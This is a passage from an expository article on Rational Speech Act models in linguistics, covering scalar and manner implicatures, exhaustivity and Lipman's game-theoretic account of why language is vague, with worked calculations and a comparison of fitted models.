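| L0 | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| L1, expecting a SoftMax speaker (α = 10) | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| L1, expecting an exact maximiser | 1.51 | 1.54 |

The SoftMax version is slower because about 30% of the "around 4" messages come from speakers with flat beliefs, so L1 can infer less from them. An exact speaker with flat beliefs always says "between". The exact second speaker's choice is stable after the switch. L2 then hears "between 2 and 6" only from speakers with flat beliefs, and the gap widens to 1.50 against 1.61. The preference for "around" here comes from the KL utility and the vague literal meaning, and randomness only delays it.

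The footnote would be right about a speaker who also wants the listener to infer what the speaker observed, as in the joint utility of Bergen and colleagues. After "around 4", an L1 who expects speakers to maximise utility exactly gives probability 0 to the observation that produces the peaked beliefs on 2 to 6, so the joint utility of the message is minus infinity. The simulation uses the marginal utility, which depends only on L1's beliefs about the value.

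But exact maximisation loses information about messages that no one sends. Suppose the two widest peaked observations were impossible and the other weights were unchanged. No exact S1 would then say "around 4", and L1 would have to divide zero by zero to interpret it. A SoftMax S1 with peaked beliefs on 2 to 6 would still say it about 20% of the time, so L1 could apply Bayes' rule. Since a SoftMax speaker's odds between two messages depend on the difference in their utilities, a listener who hears an unlikely message can consider in which state its utility would have been closest to that of the best message. The listener can learn from an exact speaker only which messages are best in each state, not how far short the others fall.

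### A plain sentence and its longer synonym

"John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" plausibly have the same literal meaning, but people usually take the longer one to suggest that he will not finish it. Linguists call an inference from a long-winded expression to an unusual situation an M-implicature (M for "manner").

Bergen and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with two states, a common one with prior probability 2/3 and a rare one with prior probability 1/3. The speaker has a short message with a cost of 1 and a long message with a cost of 2, and both are true in both states. The most efficient arrangement uses the short message for the common state and the long one for the rare state. Bergen and colleagues report that people coordinate this way in one-shot games much like this one.

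The basic RSA model cannot reproduce this result at any α or any cost. Synonyms have the same effect on L0, so the informativeness terms cancel when one divides S1's probabilities:

$$\frac{S_1(\text{long} \mid w)}{S_1(\text{short} \mid w)} = e^{-\alpha\,[C(\text{long}) - C(\text{short})]}$$

The right-hand side does not contain *w*, so the ratio is the same in both states, about 1 to 20 at α = 3. When L1 applies Bayes' rule to the long message, the ratio multiplies the weight of each state equally and cancels, so L1 has the same beliefs after either message. S2 therefore faces the same choice as S1, and the argument repeats at every level.

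With two messages available, any choice rule that responds only to differences in utility, not just SoftMax, gives the long message the same probability in every state. For an exact maximiser that probability is 0, so L1's interpretation of the long message depends on how L1 handles messages that had probability 0.

IBR can then separate the messages, but only under one reading of its rule that L1 interprets a surprise message literally. If L1 also uses the prior, it guesses the common state after either message, and S2 gains nothing by sending the long one. If L1 is instead equally likely to guess either state after a surprise message, the long message gives S2 an even chance of being understood in the rare state, while the short one gives none. S2 will then send the long message in the rare state, provided that its extra cost is less than half the value of being understood. S2 still sends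 the short message in the common state, so L2 can tell the two states apart. This separation depends on the rule for surprise messages, because maximisation alone doesn't determine how L1 interprets them.

Bergen (2016), in *Joint Inference in Pragmatic Reasoning*, connects the failure of the basic model with the problem of multiple equilibria in signalling games. The repair is lexical uncertainty, in which L1 adds up S1's behaviour over the interpretations *i* that S1 might have in mind:

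$$L_1(w \mid m) \propto P(w) \sum_i P(i)\, S_1(m \mid w, i)$$

Suppose that each message might mean "common", "rare" or "either", which gives nine equally likely interpretations of the pair. (The speaker also needs a very costly message that is always true, in case neither of the two fits the state.) If the short message means "either" and the long one means "rare", S1 in the rare state says the long one 57% of the time at α = 3, because L0 would give the rare state a probability of only 1/3 after the short one. If the long message means "common" instead, S1 in the common state says it only 14% of the time, because L0 already gives the common state a probability of 2/3 after the short one. The more precise message is worth its extra cost mainly when the true state is improbable. L1 therefore gives the rare state a probability of 0.37 after the long message and 0.32 after the short one.

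That is a small difference, but later rounds enlarge it. After the long message the probability of the rare state rises to 0.50 for L2, 0.80 for L3 and 0.99 for L4. The growth follows a simple law. Let *R* be the odds of the rare state after the long message, divided by its odds after the short one. In the next round the costs and priors cancel, and

$$R_{n+1} = (R_n)^{\alpha}$$

Here *R* goes from 1.28 to 2.09 to 9.08. Any difference between two synonyms grows when α is above 1, stays the same when α = 1, and shrinks when α is below 1. In the basic model *R* starts at 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so SoftMax reasoning cannot create a difference between synonyms.

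Exact maximisers do worse with the same nine interpretations. L1 would assign the rare state a probability of 0.43 after the long message and 0.29 after the short one, a larger difference than before. But in the rare state, the long message adds only ln(0.43/0.29), or about 0.38, to S2's utility before costs, and its cost is 1 higher, so S2 never uses it and L2 never hears it. A SoftMax S2 with α = 100 almost never uses it either, but an L2 who did hear it would be practically certain of the rare state, and S3 would start to use it. The two rules therefore give different results even when α is too high for an observer to distinguish the two S2s by their behaviour.

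With a prior of 2/3 for the common state, exact maximisers can't separate the messages in this way at any extra cost. With a prior of 0.9, they can if the extra cost is between 0.11 and 0.52.

### "Mary came", when Peter usually comes too

Mary and Peter are a couple who usually go out together. Someone asks which of them came to the party and is told "Mary came". Listeners normally conclude that Peter did not come, an inference that linguists call exhaustive. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, show that the basic RSA model can predict the opposite.

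Suppose that Mary certainly came, and that the prior probability is 0.9 that Peter came too and 0.1 that he didn't. The speaker can say "Mary came", "Mary and Peter came" or "Only Mary came". The messages have no cost, and α = 1.

| | Both came | Only Mary came |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, and L0's belief after "Mary came" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| S1's probability of saying "Mary came" | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| L1's belief after "Mary came" | 0.98 | 0.02 |

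"Mary came" is nearly as good as the full answer if both came, because L0 will assume that Peter was there too, but it is a very poor message if only Mary came. S1 therefore says it more often when both came, and hearing it makes L1 more confident that Peter came than the prior alone would. Cremers and colleagues call this an anti-exhaustive inference.

This result is worse than the one for the cookie-lover, where "some" lowered the probability of the all-state from a prior of 0.9 to 0.81. That inference was weak but went in the right direction, because the cookie speaker had no way to say "some but not all". When a model includes a precise message for each state, it needs something else to make "some" suggest the right state. Bergen and colleagues use message cost. "Some but not all" is longer than "all", so a speaker has more reason to settle for "some" in the some-but-not-all state than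 in the all-state.

Cost and prior can pull in opposite directions, and Cremers and colleagues prove exactly when the prior wins. "Mary came" raises the probability that both came if and only if

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{only Mary})} \;>\; C(\text{"Only Mary came"}) - C(\text{"Mary and Peter came"})$$

This condition does not depend on the rationality parameter α, so the error occurs at every α above 0, and a higher α usually makes it worse.

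When messages have no costs, exact maximisers avoid this result because they always use a precise message and never say "Mary came". But suppose "Mary came" is free, "Mary and Peter came" costs 0.5 and "Only Mary came" costs 1. If both came, "Mary came" has a utility of ln 0.9, or −0.11, which is higher than the −0.5 for "Mary and Peter came". If only Mary came, its utility is ln 0.1, or −2.3, which is lower than the −1 for "Only Mary came". The exact speaker therefore says "Mary came" only when Peter came too, so L1 is certain that he did when it hears this message.

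With these costs, a small change in the prior reverses what "Mary came" conveys about Peter. If the prior probability that both came is 0.60, an exact speaker says "Mary came" only when Peter stayed at home, but at 0.64 the speaker says it only when Peter came too. A SoftMax listener's beliefs change gradually from the first interpretation to the second, but the listener still ends up wrongly concluding that Peter came.

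The wrong prediction therefore comes from the prior in the utility. The speaker relies on L0 to combine the message with the prior. Removing the prior from L0, but keeping it when L1 applies Bayes' rule, makes the probability that both came move in the right direction. With the costs just given and α = 3, "Mary came" then lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.82. With the prior left in L0 and the same costs and α, the message raises it to 0.997.

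However, removing the prior altogether would also remove a plausible prediction. When L0's prior favors Peter's presence, the model predicts that a speaker is more likely to state his absence explicitly. With no message costs and α = 1, S1 says "Only Mary came" when Peter was absent 67% of the time if the two states are equally likely beforehand, and 91% of the time if his absence had a prior probability of 0.1. Most people would probably agree that an unexpected absence calls for a more explicit answer.

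### What people did with the sandwich and the soup

Cremers and colleagues tested both predictions online. Participants read about Alex, who was choosing between a sandwich and a lunch deal of a sandwich with soup. The price of the deal varied, from making the soup free to giving a discount of one dollar. Participants first used a slider to estimate how likely Alex was to buy the soup, given that Alex bought the sandwich. One group then learned what Alex had ordered and typed the answer they thought Alex would give to someone who asked. The other group read Alex's answer and moved a second slider, with their first estimate still visible.

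None of the 72 people who learned that Alex had bought both items made the anti-exhaustive choice of answering "the sandwich". When Alex had bought only the sandwich, people who had thought the soup likely gave the explicit answer "just the sandwich" slightly more often, as the model predicts.

Among listeners, 15 of 147 estimates went up after "The sandwich". These increases were most common when the first estimate was low, but the model predicts them when it is high. They look like careless answers, which have more room to go up when the first estimate is low. Prior beliefs still had a clear influence, since people who had expected the soup remained more inclined to believe in it.

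The speakers' and listeners' behavior doesn't fit together well. If speakers never say "the sandwich" after buying both items, a listener who knew this and heard "the sandwich" would give the soup a probability near 0, whatever the prior. The actual listeners were much less sure. Conversely, Cremers and colleagues could fit an RSA speaker to these listeners only by giving "the sandwich and the soup" a large negative cost, which rewards the speaker for saying it.

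Earlier results were mixed. *The role of prior beliefs in the rational speech act model of pragmatics* (Wilcox and Spector, 2019) reported anti-exhaustive interpretations but no effect of priors on what people said. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector later described those data as too noisy for firm conclusions. *The Role of Prior Belief and the QUD in Exhaustivity Inference* (Javangula, 2019) found that human listeners use their prior beliefs and that a fitted RSA listener resembles them. But the priors in that study ranged only from 0.30 to 0.80, where Cremers and colleagues would not expect the error.

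### Repairs

One kind of repair changes what the listener assumes about the prior. Degen, Tessler and Goodman proposed the "wonky worlds" model in 2015, after noticing that the basic model predicts listeners will take "Some of the marbles sank" to mean that they all did, since marbles normally sink. In their model, L1 is unsure whether the speaker assumes the usual prior or a flat one. An odd choice of words is evidence that the situation is abnormal, so L1 shifts towards the flat prior.

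With even odds between the two priors, this lowers from 0.98 to 0.77 the probability that Mary and Peter both came. But a listener who gives even odds to priors of 0.9 and 0.5 starts at 0.7, so "Mary came" has still raised the probability. Cremers and colleagues therefore object that the model works only if people don't reason with the priors they report. They also tried a version in which the listener keeps the reported prior and is unsure only about the speaker's. At even odds it gives 0.94, which is still wrong.

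Another family puts the exhaustive reading into the grammar. On this view the sentence has a silent counterpart of "only", so that "Mary came" is ambiguous between its plain meaning and "only Mary came". The models differ in who deals with the ambiguity:

- In lexical uncertainty, L1 does, as with the synonyms. A freer version also lets "Mary came" mean that both came.
- In the lexical-intentions model, which Franke and Bergen proposed in 2020, the speaker chooses a message and a meaning for it together, and L1 infers both.
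- In the supervaluationist model, the speaker does not know which meaning the listener will adopt and averages the utility over all of them.

Spector (2017), in *The pragmatics of plural predication*, introduced the supervaluationist speaker to explain why "Mary read the books" seems to mean that she read all of them, while "Mary didn't read the books" seems to mean that she read none. If a message is false on even one of its meanings, the term for that meaning in the average is minus infinity, so the speaker uses the message only when it is true on every meaning. In the party example, if Peter came too, a speaker can say "Mary came" to answer only whether Mary came, but not to say exactly who came. The listener L1 does not know which question the speaker has in mind, so L1 still assigns some probability to Peter having come. Cremers and colleagues prove that in this model "Mary came" never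 raises the probability that both did.

The first column of numbers in the table comes from applying the equations of Cremers and colleagues to Mary and Peter, with α = 1, no costs and equal probabilities for whatever the listener or speaker is unsure of. The other columns give the Akaike information criterion (AIC) for the fit to the lunch data. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better.

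| Model | Both came, after "Mary came" | AIC, costs free | AIC, costs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RSA | 0.98 | 659 | 674 |
| Wonky worlds | 0.77 | 492 | 591 |
| Wonky worlds, listener keeps own prior | 0.94 | 561 | 670 |
| Lexical uncertainty, freer version | 0.94 | 653 | 671 |
| Lexical uncertainty, "only" reading | 0.88 | 593 | 591 |
| Lexical intentions | 0.89 | 551 | 555 |
| Supervaluationist | 0.84 | 492 | 514 |

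For lexical intentions and the supervaluationist model, the table shows the better-fitting of two versions. The last column matters because the explicit answers for the two orders were both about 36 characters long, so there is little reason to give them different costs. When Cremers and colleagues required the costs to be equal, the wonky-worlds model lost its lead, and the models with a silent "only" came out ahead or level.

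In the version where the listener keeps the reported prior, the best fit has the listener certain that the speaker assumes a flat prior. This is the correction worked out above, which removes the prior from the utility but leaves it in Bayes' rule. It beats the basic model by almost 100 points when message costs are fitted freely, but by only 4 when they are equal, because with the prior out of the utility, only a difference in cost can favour the exhaustive reading.

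The fitted values of α range from 0.41 for the basic model to 1,000 for lexical uncertainty with the "only" reading. At 1,000 and with no costs, speakers maximise utility almost exactly, and the prior has no effect on interpretation. The same answers thus support opposite conclusions about how closely people maximise, depending on which meanings the modeller allows the sentences to have.

### Should the calculation know the priors at all?

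In *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, Fox and Katzir (2020) argue that models of this kind give correct results only if all the states are equally likely, so whatever computes implicatures must ignore what people actually believe. They say a model that does this shares its main architectural feature with the grammatical theory it was supposed to replace.

The main example is a simplified form of Franke's derivation of free choice. If only the apple is allowed, two of the three messages are true, so a naive speaker says "You may take an apple" half the time. If the hearer may take either fruit, all three messages are true, so the speaker says it a third of the time. With equal priors, a listener who has to name one state picks "apple only", and the derivation can proceed. If free choice instead has a prior of 1/2 and the other two states 1/4 each, multiplying each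 prior by the speaker's probability gives 1/8 for "apple only" and 1/6 for free choice. The listener then takes "You may take an apple" as permission to take either fruit.

This fault is milder than the one with Mary and Peter. The apple sentence lowers the probability of free choice from 2/3 (among the states where the sentence is true) to 4/7, but that is not enough to change the listener's guess. Taking the prior out of L0 would not help, because here the prior acts through the listener's choice of a single state, not through the speaker's utility. A listener who reported probabilities would at least shift them in the right direction.

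Fox and Katzir also deny that an influence of beliefs on implicatures is evidence for RSA. Beliefs help people decide who has the telescope in "Kim saw the student with the telescope", and nobody concludes from this that syntax contains probabilities. Similarly, beliefs might affect which alternatives a listener considers, or whether the listener hears a silent "only", without entering the computation itself. The prior's effect on the lunch listeners is compatible with this. Its effect on speakers is harder to explain without something like KL utility, because speakers are choosing between the words "the sandwich" and "just the sandwich", not between readings.

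Replies to Fox and Katzir mostly accept a division of labour between grammar and RSA models. A reading-group post, *some thoughts on fox katzir 2020* (2021), points out that much of the work on behavioural data uses RSA models to choose between readings that the grammar supplies. Fox and Katzir say they do not object to such models. Cremers and colleagues reach a similar position, in which the grammar supplies exhaustive readings and speakers choose words by trading off surprisal against cost.

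In *Iterated Rationality Models*, Frischoff instead keeps the iterated reasoning but replaces the naive speaker with one who uses weighted probabilities. Frischoff reports that this solves a major difficulty with free choice, and takes this as support for an iterated model that is a separate module. Schwarz suggests a compromise in which people compute common, default implicatures using uninformed priors, a higher α and more rounds of reasoning, and compute the rest using their actual beliefs.

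None of the repairs that use ambiguous meanings works for "around". In Égré and colleagues' simulation, the lexical-intentions model makes "around 4" entirely uninformative, and under standard lexical uncertainty the speaker ignores the shape of its own beliefs. If the radius of "around 4" might be 0, the sentence is true on every interpretation only when the value is exactly 4, so a supervaluationist speaker who wanted to convey the value could never use it to express uncertainty.

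## Mixed strategies and the question of why language is vague

No particular height separates tall people from the rest, and the same speaker may call a man of 180 cm "tall" on one day and not on the next. In *Why is Language Vague?* (2025, first version 1999), the economist Barton Lipman asks why people keep such words when they could agree that "tall" means "above 6 foot 2". He treats vagueness as a mixed strategy, in which one observation can lead to several messages, and proves that a speaker and listener with the same interests never need one. A SoftMax speaker mixes whenever more than one message is true, so the theorem applies to RSA models too, but researchers disagree about whether it applies to vagueness.

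### Why one observation may lead to different messages

Suppose people describe a third of empty plates with "some" and the rest with "all". Several different mechanisms could produce this variation.

One explanation for mixing is indifference. In a Nash equilibrium, a speaker mixes only among messages that do equally well against the listener's strategy, so a speaker can use "all" and "every one" in any proportion. But indifference cannot explain why a speaker sometimes says "some" when "all" is true. A listener who knew the speaker's habits would give the all-state a probability of 1/4 after "some" and 1 after "all", so a speaker looking at an empty plate would do better by always saying "all".

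A SoftMax speaker sometimes sends the worse message, and also responds differently to costs than a speaker who mixes out of indifference. If "every one" becomes slightly more costly than "all", the indifferent speaker stops using it, while the SoftMax speaker uses it slightly less.

The speaker may also follow a strict rule that depends on something private. For example, a speaker might say "some" whenever they have just heard someone else say it, and "all" otherwise. The choices look random to an observer, but anyone who knew what the speaker had heard could predict each one.

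Finally, a third of the population may always say "some" about an empty plate while the others never do. Franke argues in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited* that vagueness in a population is natural, because speakers learn words along different paths and perceive things differently. Averaging over their meanings blurs the boundaries. Correia and Franke point out in *Towards an ecology of vagueness* that the probabilities in a signalling model can be read this way, in which case each person's own language may be perfectly sharp.

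### Lipman's theorem

In Lipman's game, the speaker makes an observation and sends a message, and the listener responds with an action. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends only on the observation and the action. The theorem is that if any pair of strategies achieves the highest possible expected payoff, then a pair of pure strategies achieves it too, and this pair is a Nash equilibrium.

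The proof needs only the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term. A mixed strategy S chooses each pure strategy *s* with some probability *p*(*s*), so

$$V(S, L) = \sum_s p(s)\, V(s, L)$$

At least one *s* that S sometimes uses must therefore do at least as well against L as S does. Hold that *s* fixed and apply the same reasoning to the listener. Some pure strategy *l* that L sometimes uses does at least as well against *s* as L does, so

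$$V(s, l) \ge V(s, L) \ge V(S, L)$$

If S and L achieve V*, then so do *s* and *l*, since no payoff exceeds V*. Neither player can gain if only one changes strategy, because the players share the payoff and any gain would raise it above V*.

The inequality holds for any mixed pair, whether or not it is an equilibrium, and whatever produces the probabilities *p*(*s*). These might be the chances of a private event that doesn't affect the payoffs, or the shares of a population. In either case, everyone could adopt the best rule already in use without lowering the average payoff. Mixing can at most tie with a pure language, as it does when the speaker alternates between synonyms.

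Lipman illustrates the loss from mixing with a driver who must collect Mr X at an airport. The speaker knows Mr X's height but has only two words to describe it. Two other people will be waiting, and the driver can see who is tallest and who is shortest but cannot measure anyone. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the driver approaches the right person first. If heights are uniformly distributed, the best language uses one word for heights above the median and the other for heights below it. The driver approaches the tallest person on hearing the first word and the shortest on hearing the second, and succeeds 58% of the time.

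The game also has a mixed equilibrium. The speaker uses one word for middling heights and the other for both extremes, and on hearing the second word the driver tries the tallest or the shortest person at random. This succeeds only 43% of the time. The success rate stays the same if the driver always tries the tallest person after the second word, but the speaker can then raise it to 48% by using that word only for heights in the top third of the range. The driver's best response to the first word is now to try the shortest person, which raises the rate to 56%, and the speaker can raise it to 58% by moving the boundary to the median.

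A second theorem deals with another sense in which a language might be vague. Two observations may lead to different messages even though they support the same ranking of actions, so a message shifts the probabilities of the relevant answers without settling which is right. Lipman proves that giving such observations the same message loses nothing. Égré and Spector object that this is a matter of relevance, not vagueness. For example, if someone asks on which day of the week Dana was born, the reply "Dana is 28" is not vague, even though it may not settle the question.

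### Kullback-Leibler utility as a shared payoff

An RSA listener forms beliefs instead of choosing an action, and RSA messages can have costs. Neither difference matters to the proof if one treats the listener's beliefs as the action. Averaged over everything the speaker might observe, the KL utility is

$$\sum_{o, m} P(o)\, S(m \mid o) \Big[ \sum_w P_o(w) \ln L(w \mid m) - C(m) \Big] + \sum_o P(o)\, H(P_o)$$

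As before, neither player's strategy affects the entropy term, and the rest is the listener's expected logarithmic score minus the cost. If the listener wants accurate beliefs and both players care about the cost, they have this same payoff.

A listener who is 3/4 sure that cookies are left is not using a mixed strategy, because "3/4" is a single response to the message. Only the speaker uses a mixed strategy, and for a fixed listener the payoff is an average over the speaker's pure strategies, as the proof requires. The pure strategy chosen in the proof uses only messages that the mixed speaker already sent in the same situations, so if the mixed strategy is truthful, the pure language is too.

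In the cookie example at α = 1, the expected score of S1 and L1 is

$$\tfrac12\big[\tfrac23 \ln 1 + \tfrac13 \ln \tfrac14\big] + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac34 \approx -0.37$$

S1 can be seen as a mixture of two pure strategies. With probability 2/3 it says "all" about empty plates, and with probability 1/3 it says "some" whatever is on the plate. Against L1, the first strategy scores −0.14 and the second −0.84, for a weighted average of −0.37. The first strategy scores 0 once the listener adapts and treats "some" as proof that cookies are left. At α = 4 the SoftMax speaker and listener score −0.11, so the loss shrinks as α increases but disappears only in the limit.

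The averaging step fails if speakers also value saved effort, as they do when SoftMax comes from maximising expected utility plus entropy. A mixture has more entropy than the pure strategies it combines, so it can then be the best policy. In the cookie example, a mixture is best only when α is below 1, which is when the effort saved by an occasional careless "some" outweighs the information lost.

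### Is a vague word one that speakers use at random?

Lipman's argument about vagueness adds several premises to the theorem:

1. In much everyday talk, speaker and listener have the same interests.
2. Words have no meaning apart from how people use and interpret them.
3. If a speaker always sends the same message after the same observation, each message has a precise meaning, namely the set of observations that lead to it.
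4. Vagueness therefore requires a mixed strategy.
5. By the theorem, some pure language does at least as well as any mixed one.
6. Every known society nevertheless speaks a vague language, and it is hard to believe that all of them have tolerated the inefficiency for thousands of years.

Lipman concludes that the models are incomplete, not that people should change how they use words like "tall". On the first premise, Lipman accepts that noisy communication can help when interests conflict, but doubts that conflict explains why vague words are so common.

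The obvious defences of vagueness do not get around the theorem. People may say "tall" because they cannot judge heights exactly, but Lipman answers that they then observe an impression of a height, and the best language draws sharp lines between impressions. "Tall" may have to suit both newborns and basketball players, but a precise language could set the line at 15 inches for newborns and 6 foot 10 for players. A third defence is that people learn the word from clear examples and never find out where the boundary lies. Lipman finds this more plausible for "nice" than for "tall", since anyone could look up the height in a dictionary and use a tape measure. Remembering all the boundaries might be hard, but Lipman knew of no model in which a vague meaning would be easier to remember.

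Égré and Spector reject the second premise, and therefore the inference from vagueness to mixing. They describe a speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" half the time, but uses only the appropriate word for other rectangles and rhombuses. This is a mixed strategy, but both words have exact definitions, and a square is a clear case of each. They also mention a mathematician who switches at random between "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x". O'Connor (2013) similarly warns in *The Evolution of Vagueness* that a measure of vagueness based on mixing would count synonyms as vague, although synonyms need not have borderline cases.

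Vagueness does not require mixing either. A speaker who always chooses the message with the lowest KL divergence, and breaks ties by a fixed rule, uses a pure strategy. Yet after some observations this speaker chooses "around 4", whose truth conditions leave the radius open. Égré and Spector distinguish "making vague use of a word" from "making use of a vague word", and describe the SoftMax speaker's mixing as orthogonal to vagueness, meaning that a model could have either without the other.

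The cookie example supports them. If mixing made words vague, "some" and "all" would be vague at α = 1, less vague at α = 4, and precise for a speaker who always maximises utility, even though their truth conditions are the same in all three cases.

They also extend the case for vague words from "around" to "tall". If "tall" means "at least as tall as *t*" and the listener is unsure of *t*, then hearing the word raises the odds of a greater height relative to a smaller one whenever *t* might lie between them. In one example, heights run from 150 to 200 cm, and the speaker thinks 185 most likely and rules out the extremes. "Tall" then brings the listener's beliefs closer to the speaker's than any interval does. "Taller than 170 cm" excludes heights that the speaker thinks possible, while "between 155 and 195 cm" excludes none of these but doesn't show which are likely. Égré and Spector conjecture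 that, leaving aside explicit statements of probability, every vague term beats all its precise alternatives in some context. This claim is modest because they can choose both the context and the prior.

### Lipman's reply

In a postscript of February 2025, Lipman accepts that the two sides differ over the distinction between vague use and vague words. If meaning comes only from use, there is no such distinction. Whether the mathematician's formulas are vague then depends on what readers can infer from them, and readers who know the mathematician's habit will understand both perfectly.

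This answers the synonym example, but only by tightening the fourth premise, so that mixing makes a word vague only if it leaves the listener less well informed. The rectangle example is harder to answer. If the three kinds of figure are equally likely, a listener who hears "rhombus" assigns probability 1/3 to a square and 2/3 to another rhombus, so mixing does leave the listener less well informed. (The average logarithmic score is −0.64, against −0.46 if the speaker always calls squares "rhombuses".) Lipman could say that both words would be vague in this community. But then vagueness would depend on speakers' habits even when everyone agrees which figures each word fits.

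Lipman also argues that an open threshold is equivalent to a mixed strategy, since it makes no difference whether the randomness in the threshold comes from the speaker or from the world. This is true for the literal listener, L0, who interprets "around 4" like a Bayesian who believes that the speaker draws a radius at random and says "around 4" whenever the true value is within that radius of 4. But the speaker in Égré and Spector's model compares messages by their KL divergence and may always make the same choice.

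The most important reply is that the speaker could describe their beliefs precisely instead of saying "around 4". A speaker's observation amounts to a set of beliefs, and a pure strategy assigns a message to each such set. If a community could assign words to beliefs as it liked, it could reserve a word for exactly the beliefs of the speaker who says "around 4", and the divergence would be 0 instead of 0.65. In that example, "around" beats every precise statement about the number, but not a precise statement about the speaker's beliefs. Égré and Spector's account relies on such statements being harder to make or requiring more effort, which Lipman regards as critical.

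Égré and Spector concede that vague words would have no advantage if a speaker could state a whole probability distribution without effort. A sentence that lists nine probabilities plausibly takes effort. A single code word would be easy to say, but people would have to learn a separate one for every distribution, whereas "around" combines with any number. Égré and Spector also wonder whether people know their own probabilities exactly. Lipman ends the original paper by similarly suggesting that people have a vague view of the world in the first place.

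The two results are therefore compatible. Lipman's theorem covers all the ways a community could assign messages to observations, and the best of them need no mixing. As in RSA models, Égré and Spector take the literal meanings as given and ask which message a speaker should choose. They cite the philosopher Daniel Rothschild's point that even the inference from "some" to "not all" relies on the logical relation between "some" and "all". In such a model, it makes sense to treat vagueness as a property of literal meaning and mixing as a property of the choice rule.

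Lipman also praises a 2013 model by Andreas Blume and Oliver Board, in which speakers differ in which messages they can use, and each speaker's set of messages is private. The speaker follows an exact rule, but a listener who hears a plain word cannot tell whether it reflects what the speaker saw or the lack of a better word. In Lipman's view this avoids the problem about reporting beliefs, although Égré and Spector's account of the vague words themselves seems more natural.

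### Noisy players who expect noise

If vagueness brings no benefit in Lipman's game, it might still be the result of some limitation that people cannot avoid. One candidate is noise in their choices. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define an equilibrium for players who choose better options more often but not always, and who expect the same of each other. In the version with the SoftMax rule, the speaker's and listener's probabilities have to satisfy two conditions together:

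$$S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, EU(m \mid w, L)\big), \qquad L(a \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, EU(a \mid m, S)\big)$$

Here *a* is the listener's action, and each expected payoff includes the effect of the other player's noise. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that such an equilibrium exists and that the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

An RSA model differs in that it starts from literal meanings and usually stops after a few rounds, and its listener reports beliefs without adding noise. The starting point matters a great deal. Take Lewis's smallest game again, where messages have no prior meaning, and fix one of its two signalling systems as the convention. Let *x* be the probability that the speaker follows it minus the probability that the speaker does not, and let *y* be the same difference for the listener. The speaker's expected gain from following the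 convention is *y* and the listener's is *x*, so the SoftMax rule gives

$$x = \tanh(\alpha y / 2), \qquad y = \tanh(\alpha x / 2)$$

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. One solution is always *x* = *y* = 0, which means that both players choose at random and communicate nothing. Another solution appears only when α is above 2. At α = 3, each player can follow the convention 93% of the time, and the listener then acts correctly 87% of the time. Speakers who begin with shared literal meanings don't face this threshold, because even the literal listener responds differently to different messages.

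Michael Franke, Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij used this kind of equilibrium in 2011 to explain blurred categories, as Correia and Franke describe. Their speaker and listener play a game in which the listener guesses a point on a scale, and both score higher the closer the guess is to the true point. Suppose heights run from 40 to 280 cm, all equally likely, and there are two words. In the best language, the speaker switches words at a completely sharp boundary of 160 cm, and the listener guesses 100 cm after one word and 220 cm after the other.

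With SoftMax choice, the boundary between the two words blurs. The words are almost equally good for someone just above 160 cm, so the speaker uses both, and prefers one more strongly as the height moves away from the boundary. If the payoff falls by 1 for each centimetre of error, α is 0.1, and the listener's guesses stay at 100 cm and 220 cm, the speaker says "tall" 55% of the time at 161 cm, 88% at 170 cm and 98% at 180 cm. For low values of α, Franke, Jäger and van Rooij found only equilibria in which the players choose at random, as in the smaller game.

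Franke and Correia, in *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games*, raise an objection to this model. "Tall" and "short" are both poor descriptions of a giant, because the listener's guess will be far off either way, so a SoftMax speaker would be nearly indifferent between them. But if each centimetre of error lowers the payoff by the same amount, the preference for "tall" does not weaken at great heights. The objection holds if the payoff levels off towards 0. For example, with a payoff of exp(−(*d*/40)²) for an error of *d* cm, α = 10 and the same guesses, the speaker would call a person of 170 cm "short" 16% of the time and a person of 280 cm "short" 26% of the time.

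McKelvey and Palfrey's general concept also explains little without a restriction on the noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that, without further assumptions, the concept can fit any behaviour in any game of the standard form. The SoftMax version rules some behaviour out, since a player cannot choose a worse option more often than a better one.

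In this model, the boundary is blurred because speakers' choices are noisy, and they would communicate better if they could calculate more exactly. The model therefore explains how vagueness could survive, but it gives no reason to prefer vague language.

In the other model from 2011, each player remembers only a limited number of past exchanges and gives the best reply to what they remember. Players with different histories draw the line in slightly different places. The boundary is blurred when averaged over the population, but each player's own boundary is sharp, so the model does not explain why a single person hesitates over a borderline case.

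### Learning and imitation with imperfect perception

Franke and Correia place the noise in perception instead. People confuse similar things even under laboratory conditions. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed two people 16 semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line. They identified the right one in only about 44% and 35% of more than 9,000 trials, respectively.

In Franke and Correia's model, people copy what works for others. Someone who sees a state *w* notices which message another person sends and adopts it with a probability that depends on its expected payoff. But the two may perceive the state differently, so a word that suits one height can spread to neighbouring heights. From one step to the next, the speakers' strategy changes to

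$$S'(m \mid w) \propto Q(m \mid w) \times EU(m \mid w, L)$$

where Q(*m* | *w*) is the probability that a person who perceives *w* sees somebody else send *m*. With perfect perception, Q is simply the current strategy S, and the rule becomes the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. Listeners imitate each other in a similar way and may also miss the response they intend.

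Franke and Correia ran simulations with two messages, up to 90 states and a limit of 200 steps. In one run with perfect perception, the speakers' boundaries were sharp, but one word covered separate stretches of the scale and the language had not settled when the run ended. The payoff was 99% of the maximum. With slight imprecision and the same settings, the language settled after 99 steps. Each word covered one continuous region, with a gradual transition between the two regions, and the payoff was 95%.

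This model handles giants correctly, because nobody mistakes a giant for a dwarf. It is also consistent with each person applying a fixed rule to the height they perceive. The same person may then use different words for the same height because it looks different to them on different occasions, and an observer cannot see that difference in perception.

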